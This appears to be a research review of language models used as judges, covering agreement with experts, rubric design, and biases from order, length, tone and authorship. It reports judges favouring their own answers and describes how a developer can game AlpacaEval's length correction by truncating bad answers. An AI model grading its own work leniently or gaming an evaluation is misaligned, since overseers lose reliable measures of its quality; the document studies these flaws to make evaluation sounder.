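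Model judges also diverge from human readers on longer fiction. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a judge's scores for 15 complete stories had a correlation of 0.55 with human readers' scores, and only 0.38 for style and creativity. The judge scored the stories an average of 5.71 points out of 100 higher than the readers did, but it ranked the three writing systems in the same order.

Long-form RewardBench also covers long outputs, but models made its labels, so it can't show whether judges agree with experts. A judge that scores well on it agrees with other models, which may have the same preferences and miss the same errors.

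### Ranking systems and judging single reports

For research reports, the highest agreement figures usually describe whole systems. *LifeSearch* (2026) had annotators rank reports from seven systems on 30 everyday and work tasks. The system ranking by rubric score had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the human ranking, and the top four were identical. Each system's rank is based on 30 reports, so the correlation is little evidence of agreement on individual reports.

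Hwang and colleagues measured agreement with experts on one set of computer science reports, both for the ranking of six systems (Kendall's coefficient 0.40) and for individual reports (0.25). The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the same choice as an expert on 51.6% of pairs, close to the 55.0% agreement between two experts. On pairs where the experts agreed with each other, it matched them 62.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Other judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, gave similar results, with agreement rates between 51.5% and 57.1%.

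Removing one system, Elicit, raised the correlation between the two rankings of systems from 0.40 to 0.70. Experts liked Elicit's reports less than the judge did, perhaps because the researchers had reformatted all the reports to look alike. With so few systems, including or excluding one can change whether a judge looks mediocre or good.

Wu and colleagues got much higher agreement from a newer judge, GPT-5.5. For each of 80 pairs, it read both reports in full and gave one overall verdict, which matched the human choice 83.75% of the time. The stronger judge may explain part of the gap, but the comparison was also easier. The systems ranged from very good to poor, and people declared a tie on only seven pairs. A single member of the project team labelled each pair, so the 83.75% measures agreement with one informed reader, not outside experts.

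Ties remain a weakness. The more elaborate, rubric-based method from the same study identified the more useful report in 94.5% of the 73 pairs that had a winner, but it got all seven ties wrong.

### Newer judges

Newer judges don't always agree more closely with people. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 rubric verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest, had a macro-F1 of 0.893, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 0.865 and Qwen 3.8 Max at 0.840. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which covers military planning, Claude Opus 5 had a kappa of 0.34 with the majority of four trained planners, compared with 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.54 for the benchmark's main judge. When the researchers treated the main judge as a fifth planner, its average kappa with the other four was 0.40, close to the planners' kappa of 0.42 with one another.

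*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a similar result for research proposals. Two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The best three model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. These judges are probably a little worse than an expert, because a third expert whose scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each of the other two experts' scores would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average.

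Model judges can agree with experts about which texts are better but disagree about how good they are. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models grade 56 student projects, each with code and a paper of roughly 5 to 20 pages. Teaching assistants had already graded the projects on the same 22 rubric items, worth 100 points in total.

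| Grader | Correlation with assistants' marks | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | −21.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −40.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.68 | −26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | −48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | −6.3 |

Opus 5.5 ranked the projects most like the assistants did, but its marks averaged 41 points lower. Correlation doesn't measure this gap, because subtracting 41 points from every mark leaves the correlation unchanged. Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants' average mark but was the worst at telling good projects from bad ones. The assistants' marks aren't necessarily right either, since they were marking beginners and may have been lenient, while the models applied a strict rubric literally.

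Alexander also planted errors in copies of one model-written project to see whether the graders would react. The untouched project averaged 95%. A copy with invented data averaged 14%, because the rubric gives zero for simulated data and six of the seven graders applied that rule, while the seventh, Haiku 4.5, gave it 100%. The other errors barely lowered the average. A copy with a false main finding still averaged 92%, and one that named the wrong data source averaged 93%.

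This is partly due to the rubric, which has 26 items, so a grader who spots a false finding may deduct only a few points on one item. But Opus 5.5 gave the copy with the false finding 82%, the same score it gave the original. The error would matter far more to a reader who relied on the paper's conclusion than it did to the score.

### What each view can claim

GPT-5.5's overall verdicts matched 83.75% of the human choices. The rubric-based method matched only slightly more, at 86.25%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to 8.75 points. The scoring methods of the benchmarks that supplied the tasks, which use references and rubrics, matched only 63.75%. Asking a strong model directly is hard to beat for predicting which of two research reports a reader will prefer. The evidence for overall verdicts is much weaker in creative writing, where untrained judges did little better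 than chance once the obvious faults were gone.

Rubrics do best on narrow questions. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tests a judge on financial models, which are spreadsheets rather than prose. The judge matched the experts' consensus on 86.7% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other on 89.4%. The judge's agreement was 91.2% on the most mechanical criteria and 82.9% on valuation, which takes more judgment.

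Even accurate verdicts on individual criteria have to be combined into a score that matches experts' ratings. In *DRBench Pro*, three experts rated 72 reports, and the share of criteria a report met correlated at 0.60 with their overall ratings. The researchers then arranged the same criteria in a tree of topics and subtopics. Their new score gave each main topic equal weight and rewarded reports that followed a line of inquiry in depth. It used the same verdicts from the judge, but the correlation rose to 0.83. The test covered only 12 tasks, but it suggests that some of the disagreement blamed on judges comes from how evaluators combine the verdicts.

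The evidence that judges need references is less direct. Judges did better on tasks with clear anchors, which fits the view that a judge needs something to check against, but an anchor doesn't have to be a reference answer. When Wu and colleagues compared their method with human choices on separate qualities, agreement was lowest for evidence (58.75%) and highest for reasoning (78.75%). Supporters of fact checking could argue that the human reader was wrong about evidence, but the study can't show whether that is true.

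Many of these figures don't measure agreement with specialists, because the labels came from Reddit voters, annotators or members of a research team. Hwang and colleagues tested whether deeper expertise matters by having experts compare reports on questions close to their own fields, then on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. The judge matched the experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of the first set and 57.3% of the second. The sets had only 60 and 75 pairs, so the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, model judges evaluate reports more like a well-informed general researcher than like a specialist who would notice subtle errors.

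## Does a written rubric make the verdict reliable?

A verdict can be unreliable even when the judge has a rubric. If the rubric for the sea-wall report asks for a cost, an alternative and a consistent flood estimate, but not whether the town floods, a judge could apply it perfectly and still pass a useless report. If the rubric did ask about floods, the judge could mark the criterion as met just because the report contains the word. The verdict could also change if someone reworded "consistent" in the rubric as "the same throughout". Researchers have tested for all three problems, and badly chosen criteria seem to be the most serious.

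### Are the criteria the right ones?

Few evaluators can pay an expert to write a rubric for every prompt, so many have a model write it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much less accurate judges are with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones. They took 1,147 pairs of answers, mostly to chat, coding and science questions, for which people had already chosen the better answer. They kept only hard pairs, such as those where the worse answer was better formatted or at least 1.5 times as long. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each judge then chose between the answers without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human-written one. The table gives the accuracy of five of the seven judges.

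| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. Writing its own rubric helped DeepSeek a lot, but raised the other judges' scores by only 2 to 7 points. The low scores without a rubric aren't typical, because the researchers had picked pairs that would mislead a judge. The gap between the human rubrics and the judges' own may also be somewhat exaggerated. The annotators probably shared some assumptions with the people who chose the better answers, which would help their rubrics predict those choices.

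In one example, a user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, but the model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt.

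Models write better rubrics when they are given examples. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model. The new rubrics miss fewer of the human criteria and add fewer irrelevant ones, but they contain more repetition and are still worse than human rubrics. The study also found that a rubric closer to the human one doesn't always grade better, so the number of matched criteria is only a rough measure of how well a rubric grades.

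*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings from model-written rubrics with rankings from expert-written ones. Its system has GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for faults the rubric doesn't cover and removes criteria that weak or evasive answers can meet. The researchers ranked eight models' answers to each task with the finished rubric and again with an expert's. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, over four benchmarks, was 0.428, up from 0.359 for a first draft. That leaves a lot of disagreement about which answers are best, although a correlation of 1 isn't realistic because two experts would also write different rubrics. On the RubricBench pairs, the system was right 59.8% of the time, even though the researchers counted only pairs with clearly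 different scores.

### Does the judge apply them correctly?

Even with human-written rubrics, the best judge in RubricBench got about 15% of the pairs wrong. Some of those pairs may have had no clear winner, but Zhang and colleagues also found judges that applied a criterion correctly and then disregarded the result. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge marked the second answer as lacking one but still chose it because it explained the problem better.

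When a judge chooses between answers, such lapses are mixed with other errors, so checking its verdicts on single criteria is a cleaner test. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 such checks on long outputs from AI agents. Hired annotators and a separate internal team each labelled the whole set, and the researchers settled disagreements by rechecking the output. Labelling everything twice matters because a judge that disagrees with a single hurried annotator may well be right. The benchmark sorts criteria by the ability needed to check them and scores judges by balanced accuracy.

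The kind of criterion makes a large difference. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares four automated judges of agents' work. One of them graded each criterion from the record of what the agent did, without opening the finished files. Its highest error rates on two sets of tasks were:

| What the criterion required the judge to check | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Whether data in different parts of the work match | 20.0% |
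| Governance and strategic narrative | 17.2% |
| Visual presentation and style | 17.0% |
| Accounting logic and conventions | 16.2% |

Opening the files should help with presentation, but all four judges had trouble matching data across parts. A judge needs that skill to detect contradictions between sections of a report.

Criteria that call for an opinion are also difficult. *Autorubric* had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade research reports on 931 expert criteria. The two models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or about depth. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no criterion, one is wrong, so their average error rate on critical analysis was at least about 14%, and higher if they sometimes made the same mistake.

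The choice between strong judges seems to matter less. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,593 human-written criteria for research reports, many of which are well over 5,000 tokens long. Nine annotators graded 303 reports, and three model judges graded the same ones. The table shows the range of each judge's macro-F1 over reports from three research systems.

| Judge | Met or not met | With "partly met" as a third option |
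|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous, and Huang and colleagues also got higher scores with two options in DRBench Pro. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because random guessing would score about 0.5 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. Most of the drop in scores with three labels could come from the extra label.

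### Do small changes of wording matter?

A judge may give different verdicts on identical requests, so a fair test of wording has to account for that variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares how often a judge's verdicts agree when the request is repeated exactly and when it is reworded. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others.

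Even the numbers attached to the grades can affect the result. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels, so that the description for a 5 was now labeled 1, then converted the scores back. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would agree with its earlier verdicts as often as when it repeated the original test. Agreement never exceeded that baseline in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and every judge was affected to some extent.

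Judges can also react too little when a criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looks for signs that judges rely on the rubric's text without properly checking the answer. The researchers trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric alone, and these did better than always predicting the most common verdict.

The result could arise without any error by the judge, because some criteria are met more often than others. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes, and answers meet half the criteria 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Always predicting "met" would be right 60% of the time, while a classifier that recognises the two kinds of criteria would be right 80% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' verdicts on HealthBench also depend partly on the criterion. The result would be more worrying if the rubric predicted the judge's verdicts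 better than it predicted experts' verdicts on the same answers.

The study's second experiment is harder to dismiss. The researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the meaning of each criterion, leaving the conversation and answer unchanged. Each verdict should then have switched from "met" to "not met" or vice versa, but this happened for only 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

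Some of those unchanged verdicts may have been correct. If "clearly explains when to see a doctor" becomes "explains unclearly when to see a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors fails both versions. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, so such cases probably account for only some of the unchanged verdicts. The judge seems to have graded many answers on its general impression of them or on what such criteria usually require.

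An edited rubric can pass a test and still make the judge less accurate in another domain. An evaluator would normally run the judge on a benchmark with trusted labels and keep the edit if accuracy held up. *When Rubrics Backfire* studies edits that passed this kind of check, seemed natural and kept the same criteria, but lowered accuracy in a different domain by up to 27.9%. For example, adding that a good answer is "direct and complete" might make no difference on travel questions but lead the judge to favor detailed replies when a request is dangerous.

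The 27.9% is the worst result across several datasets and models, so a typical edit probably does much less harm. But the judges' preferences shifted in a consistent direction, which random variation wouldn't explain. An evaluator who plans to grade medical reports should therefore test the final wording on them, even if it has already passed a general benchmark.

### How far the proposed remedies help

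Model-written criteria have produced poor results, but rubric advocates can reasonably reply that experts should write the criteria. RubricBench supports this, as does an experiment by Sharma and colleagues. When they had a model expand the human-written criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 on one system's reports fell from 0.760 to 0.564, probably because the rewriting changed what some criteria meant. Adding short examples to the original criteria raised the score slightly, from 0.733 to 0.760.

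Experts can write poor rubrics too, though. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the expert criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. Hwang and colleagues compared their automatically built rubrics for scientific questions with human-written ones and with rubrics that a model wrote from memory. The automatically built rubrics won 70% of the comparisons they were in, and the human-written ones won 28% of theirs. Hwang and colleagues were testing their own method, and a rubric that looks better may not give better verdicts, but the result counts against assuming that any human-written rubric is good enough.

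A test with lawyers gives more reason to doubt expert rubrics. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set through the prompt. Then 51 lawyers scored the work with expert rubrics or compared it in pairs. The ranking from rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.150 with the intended ranking, compared with 0.908 for pairwise choices. In single comparisons, the better work got the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, while lawyers choosing directly picked it 66.9% of the time. Scoring with rubrics also took more than twice as long as comparing pairs. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the criteria usually didn't separate the levels.

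However, the better work also tended to be longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues changed which text was longer and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance. If the same share applied to the 66.9%, removing the effect of length would lower it to about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these rubrics missed the intended differences than that direct comparison would have found them if length had not differed.

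Using several judges is a common remedy for errors in applying criteria, but it helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently would reach the right majority verdict 89.6% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that judges' mistakes tend to overlap. It compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The median of three judges never beat the best single judge. A panel can still make sense for someone who doesn't know which judge is best, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

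Calibrating a judge on human labels helps when the judge is too strict or too lenient. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether judges could recognise medical answers that clinicians considered incomplete. Adding graded examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's F1 for incomplete answers from 0.07 to 0.61, but the judges became no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Their AUC, the chance that a random complete answer gets a higher score than a random incomplete one, stayed between 0.49 and 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. The examples had mainly made the judges label more answers incomplete. That can bring an average closer to the clinicians', but it doesn't make the verdict on a particular answer reliable.

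Changes to the prompt also have to suit the judge. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* had judges grade each criterion of an essay rubric separately, with and without added context and examples. On one essay task, the additions improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five aspects of writing but reduced Llama 3.1 70B's on three of them. To reduce sensitivity to wording, *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns the rubric into a fixed specification and adjusts the distribution of scores afterwards. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this made the scores less sensitive to rewording and to the order of the criteria.

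The last remedy is to drop criteria on which judges disagree, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do. Three or more judges apply each criterion to a set of texts, and the criterion gets the score

(1 + number of texts on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of texts)

The strictest version keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. A criterion on which all the judges agree for 14 of 15 reports scores 15/17, or 0.88, and is kept. If they all agree for only 12, it scores 13/17, or 0.76, and is dropped. On legal tasks, this filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Choosing the criteria this way requires at least three judges but no human labels.

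Filtering out criteria produces the clearest gain of any remedy that doesn't need experts, but part of that gain comes from removing the hardest questions. On financial reports, the strictest filter dropped more than half the criteria. The judges in *Autorubric* disagreed most about critical analysis, so filtering could remove those criteria and leave a rubric that mostly checks whether a report mentions certain things.

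An even stricter rule is to keep a criterion only if all judges agree on every text. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) applies this rule with three judges and tests it against experienced financial analysts. The analysts also split on 371 of the 616 checks on which the judges split. They were unanimous on the other 245, so in those cases the judges' disagreement didn't mean that the criterion was unclear. Chen and colleagues calculate that if three judges each make independent errors on 4.5% of checks, they will agree on all ten reports for only about a quarter of the criteria, however good the criteria are.

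Rewriting the disputed criteria would keep them in the rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them and tested the results with five judges on three datasets. On news summaries, the judges agreed with one another more, and the gain was much larger than from rewriting other criteria chosen at random. Their agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On medical conversations and chat replies, the rewriting produced no clear gain in agreement, either among the judges or with human experts.

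## How order, length, style and authorship sway the judge

Judges can agree and still be wrong if they all react to the same irrelevant feature. Researchers test for this by changing one feature of a text or prompt and checking whether the verdict changes. Order is easy to test, because swapping two texts leaves both unchanged. Length is harder, because a longer text usually has more content. Authorship is hardest, because when a model prefers its own answer, that answer may be better.

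### Order

The swap test gives the judge each pair of texts twice, once in each order. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers a different text after the swap. Position bias is the distance between the first text's share of wins and 50%. Suppose a judge changes its preference on 20 of 100 pairs. If it chose the first text both times on all 20, first texts won 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%, and the position bias is 10 percentage points. If it chose the first text both times on ten of those pairs and the second text both times on the other ten, the flip rate is still 20% but the position bias is zero, and the judge may just be unsure.

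Judges also change some verdicts when they get the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract those changes when they measure the effect of swapping the answers. After this correction, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and at least 21 in 100 for two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

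Random variation alone can't make a judge reverse more than 50% of its verdicts, on average, when the order of two texts is swapped. If the judge picks text A with probability p in either order, and its two verdicts are independent, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four older families of open-weight models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts, and one of them, Gemma 2, reversed 78.8%, so these judges must often have chosen a text because of its position.

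Position bias still varies a lot between judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured it for 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. Qwen was also the most consistent judge when they repeated a prompt, so repeating prompts can't replace swapping the texts. The median flip rate was higher on harder questions, rising from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively right answers.

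A judge can also pass the swap test on one task and fail it on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the order of the summaries affected the model's verdict. The model chose whichever summary came second in both orderings in 794 of these cases, and whichever came first in one.

There is less evidence on long material. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares long records of coding agents' work, ran the swap test on two pairs of agents. All five of its measures favoured the same agent in both orders. The measures are averages, so individual verdicts may still have flipped.

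The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough. Lukassen and colleagues included that instruction in their prompt, but all eight decision models they tested, which return probabilities instead of text, still had a position bias. Averaging each model's probabilities over both orders took twice the computation but removed the bias, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

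When a judge that returns only a verdict sees each pair in both orders, counting a split verdict as a tie removes the effect of order but also discards any weak, real preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the order lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading pairs. Ties could explain this. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 20% and split on 20%. Judging each pair once in a random order gives 70% accuracy, but judging it in both orders gives 60% if ties count as errors.

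Order can matter even when the judge sees only one text. If a rubric describes the scores from 1 to 5, a judge may favour a score because of its position in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this by giving six open-weight judges each rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the score listed first 12% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

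The order of the criteria matters too if the judge scores several in one reply. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Xu and colleagues also compared scores from the usual order of the score descriptions with scores averaged over different orders. The highest-scoring answer differed between the two methods for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. This matters in training, where a model learns from the highest-scoring answer.

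Averaging over a few random orders works about as well as using a carefully balanced set. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. Adding worked examples of the lowest and highest scores cut the judges' preference for certain positions by about a third. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference here either. Averaging out the order effect improved agreement with people mainly for strongly biased judges, since the others disagreed with people for different reasons.

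### Length and style

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests that length matters much less than it did in 2023. But a correlation near zero can also occur when two opposite reactions cancel out, such as rewarding useful detail and punishing padding.

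Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of quality by lengthening an answer without improving it. *Judging the Judges*, which compares ways of reducing bias, tested five judges this way in April 2026. On a measure where zero means no preference, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama favoured the padded answers, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). The researchers also cut some answers short, so that the longer version was more complete, and all five judges chose the longer version 88% to 100% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore tell detail from filler, while the other three seemed to favour longer answers in both cases.

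Newer judges may overcorrect for length. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five 2026 judges switched to the worse one often enough to meet the study's threshold for bias, 5 verdicts in 100. Older tests usually padded the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding would look accurate because its bias favored the right answer. Padding each answer in turn avoids this problem.

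Outside such experiments, length bias is hard to tell from a fair preference for fuller answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank one another's answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the answering model and the answer's position in the prompt. The longer answers may have been more complete, and the physicians' review that could settle this isn't finished. In the worst cases, judges have given high scores to answers with no relevant content.

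Simple features can predict people's preferences about as well as leading model judges do. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large set of human preferences between long-form answers, tested this with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. With nine features taken from a rubric, the regression chose the preferred answer about 68% of the time. Giving GPT-4o detailed definitions of those features barely improved its accuracy. This doesn't show that judges rely on the same features, but an evaluator who claims that a judge understands long answers should first check that it predicts preferences better than such a regression.

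Tone had the strongest effect of any feature Lukassen and colleagues tested. They took pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and rewrote the clearer one in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. A typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models reacted similarly. Part of this effect may be a fair response to worse writing, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, and some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none.

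Invented citations also made an answer less likely to be chosen. For the typical decision model, adding one to the better answer cut accuracy from 66% to 41%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 81%. Some of the citations were implausible, so penalizing them may have been reasonable. A test with real citations would be more informative. A note saying that most people preferred one of the answers had little effect on the 2026 language models, but it did affect five of the eight decision models.

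No prompt fixes all of these biases. In *Judging the Judges*, asking for step-by-step reasoning was the best single strategy on the misleading pairs for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama. But in one of its comparisons, only 2 of 20 combinations of judge and strategy had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple testing. Because some judges favour longer answers and others shorter ones, a warning against favouring long answers could help one judge and make another worse. An evaluator should therefore test the chosen judge on padded and shortened versions of the texts it will grade.

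### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Another approach is to leave the judge unchanged and correct its win rates afterwards. In AlpacaEval, models answer 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In 2024 the win rate was easy to manipulate. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

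Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Their method starts from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the difference between two models' strengths determines the probability of a win, and adds two terms. The probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

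where

z = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term is the difference in overall strength. In the second, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the model's wins depend on length. The third term allows for some instructions suiting the baseline better than others.

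Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their win rates still add up to 100%, and a model still scores 50% against itself. A computer finds the values that best predict the judge's verdicts. It then sets d to zero to remove the length term and averages P over all the instructions to get the corrected win rate.

Suppose a model is as strong as the baseline, the instruction term is zero and φ is 1. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, z is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the model has a 68% chance of winning. Setting the length difference d to zero lowers that chance to 50%, which is correct if the extra words are padding.

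The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. The baseline's scores with the concise and detailed prompts moved to 41.9% and 51.6%, and the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That ranking comes from quick votes, so the rise isn't evidence that the corrected scores are closer to experts' judgment.

The regression can't show why longer answers win, however. Suppose a model writes more about drugs with more dangerous side effects, and beats the baseline on those questions because it lists side effects that the baseline leaves out. The data contain only wins and lengths, so the regression attributes the wins to length. In the numerical example, setting d to zero would still lower the model's win rate from 68% to 50%, even though the model deserved the 68%.

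The method can also miss padding. If a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by a similar amount on every instruction, the regression has little basis for separating the effect of length from the model's overall strength.

A developer could game Dubois and colleagues' length correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the correction would discount them. This raised one model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the gain by holding the length coefficient φ closer to zero, but the manipulated model still scored 12.2%.

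Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes equal length is the right basis for comparison. That assumption is reasonable for short chat instructions, where extra words often add little, but it is harder to defend for research reports, because a 7,000-word report may need its length to cover what a 2,000-word report omits.

### When a judge grades its own text

A judge may give its own answers a high win rate because they are well written, so measuring self-preference requires an independent estimate of how good the answers are. For example, a judge that gives its own answers a 70% win rate isn't biased if impartial experts would also prefer them 70% of the time.

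Ansari and colleagues measured each model's bias toward its own answers by comparing its rankings with those of the other judges. All eight models ranked the same eight answers to each medical question without knowing which model had written each one. The bias is the average place that the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the place its own model gave it. If the others put it fifth on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is +3. The table shows the bias for five of the eight models, with average places calculated from the published win rates and rankings. A model's win rate is the share of rival answers that it ranked below its own.

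| Model | Win rate in its own rankings | Place given by itself | Place given by the others | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Opus had the highest win rate, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Sol's win rate was lower, but its bias was three times as large as Opus's. Removing the rubric made little difference, with an average bias of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. In conversations with simulated patients, the average bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

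The other judges' average can also be wrong. A model that treats a certain warning as important will include it in its answer and then reward the answer for including it, and the model may be right about the warning even if the other seven disagree. Ansari and colleagues have shown that models judge their own answers differently than other models do, but only the unfinished physicians' review can show whose judgments are closer to the experts'.

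Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a test. They look at criteria that a text fails and measure how often the judge wrongly marks them as met:

ratio = error rate on the judge's own failures / error rate on other models' failures

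A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with everyone. Self-preference persisted on these objective criteria.

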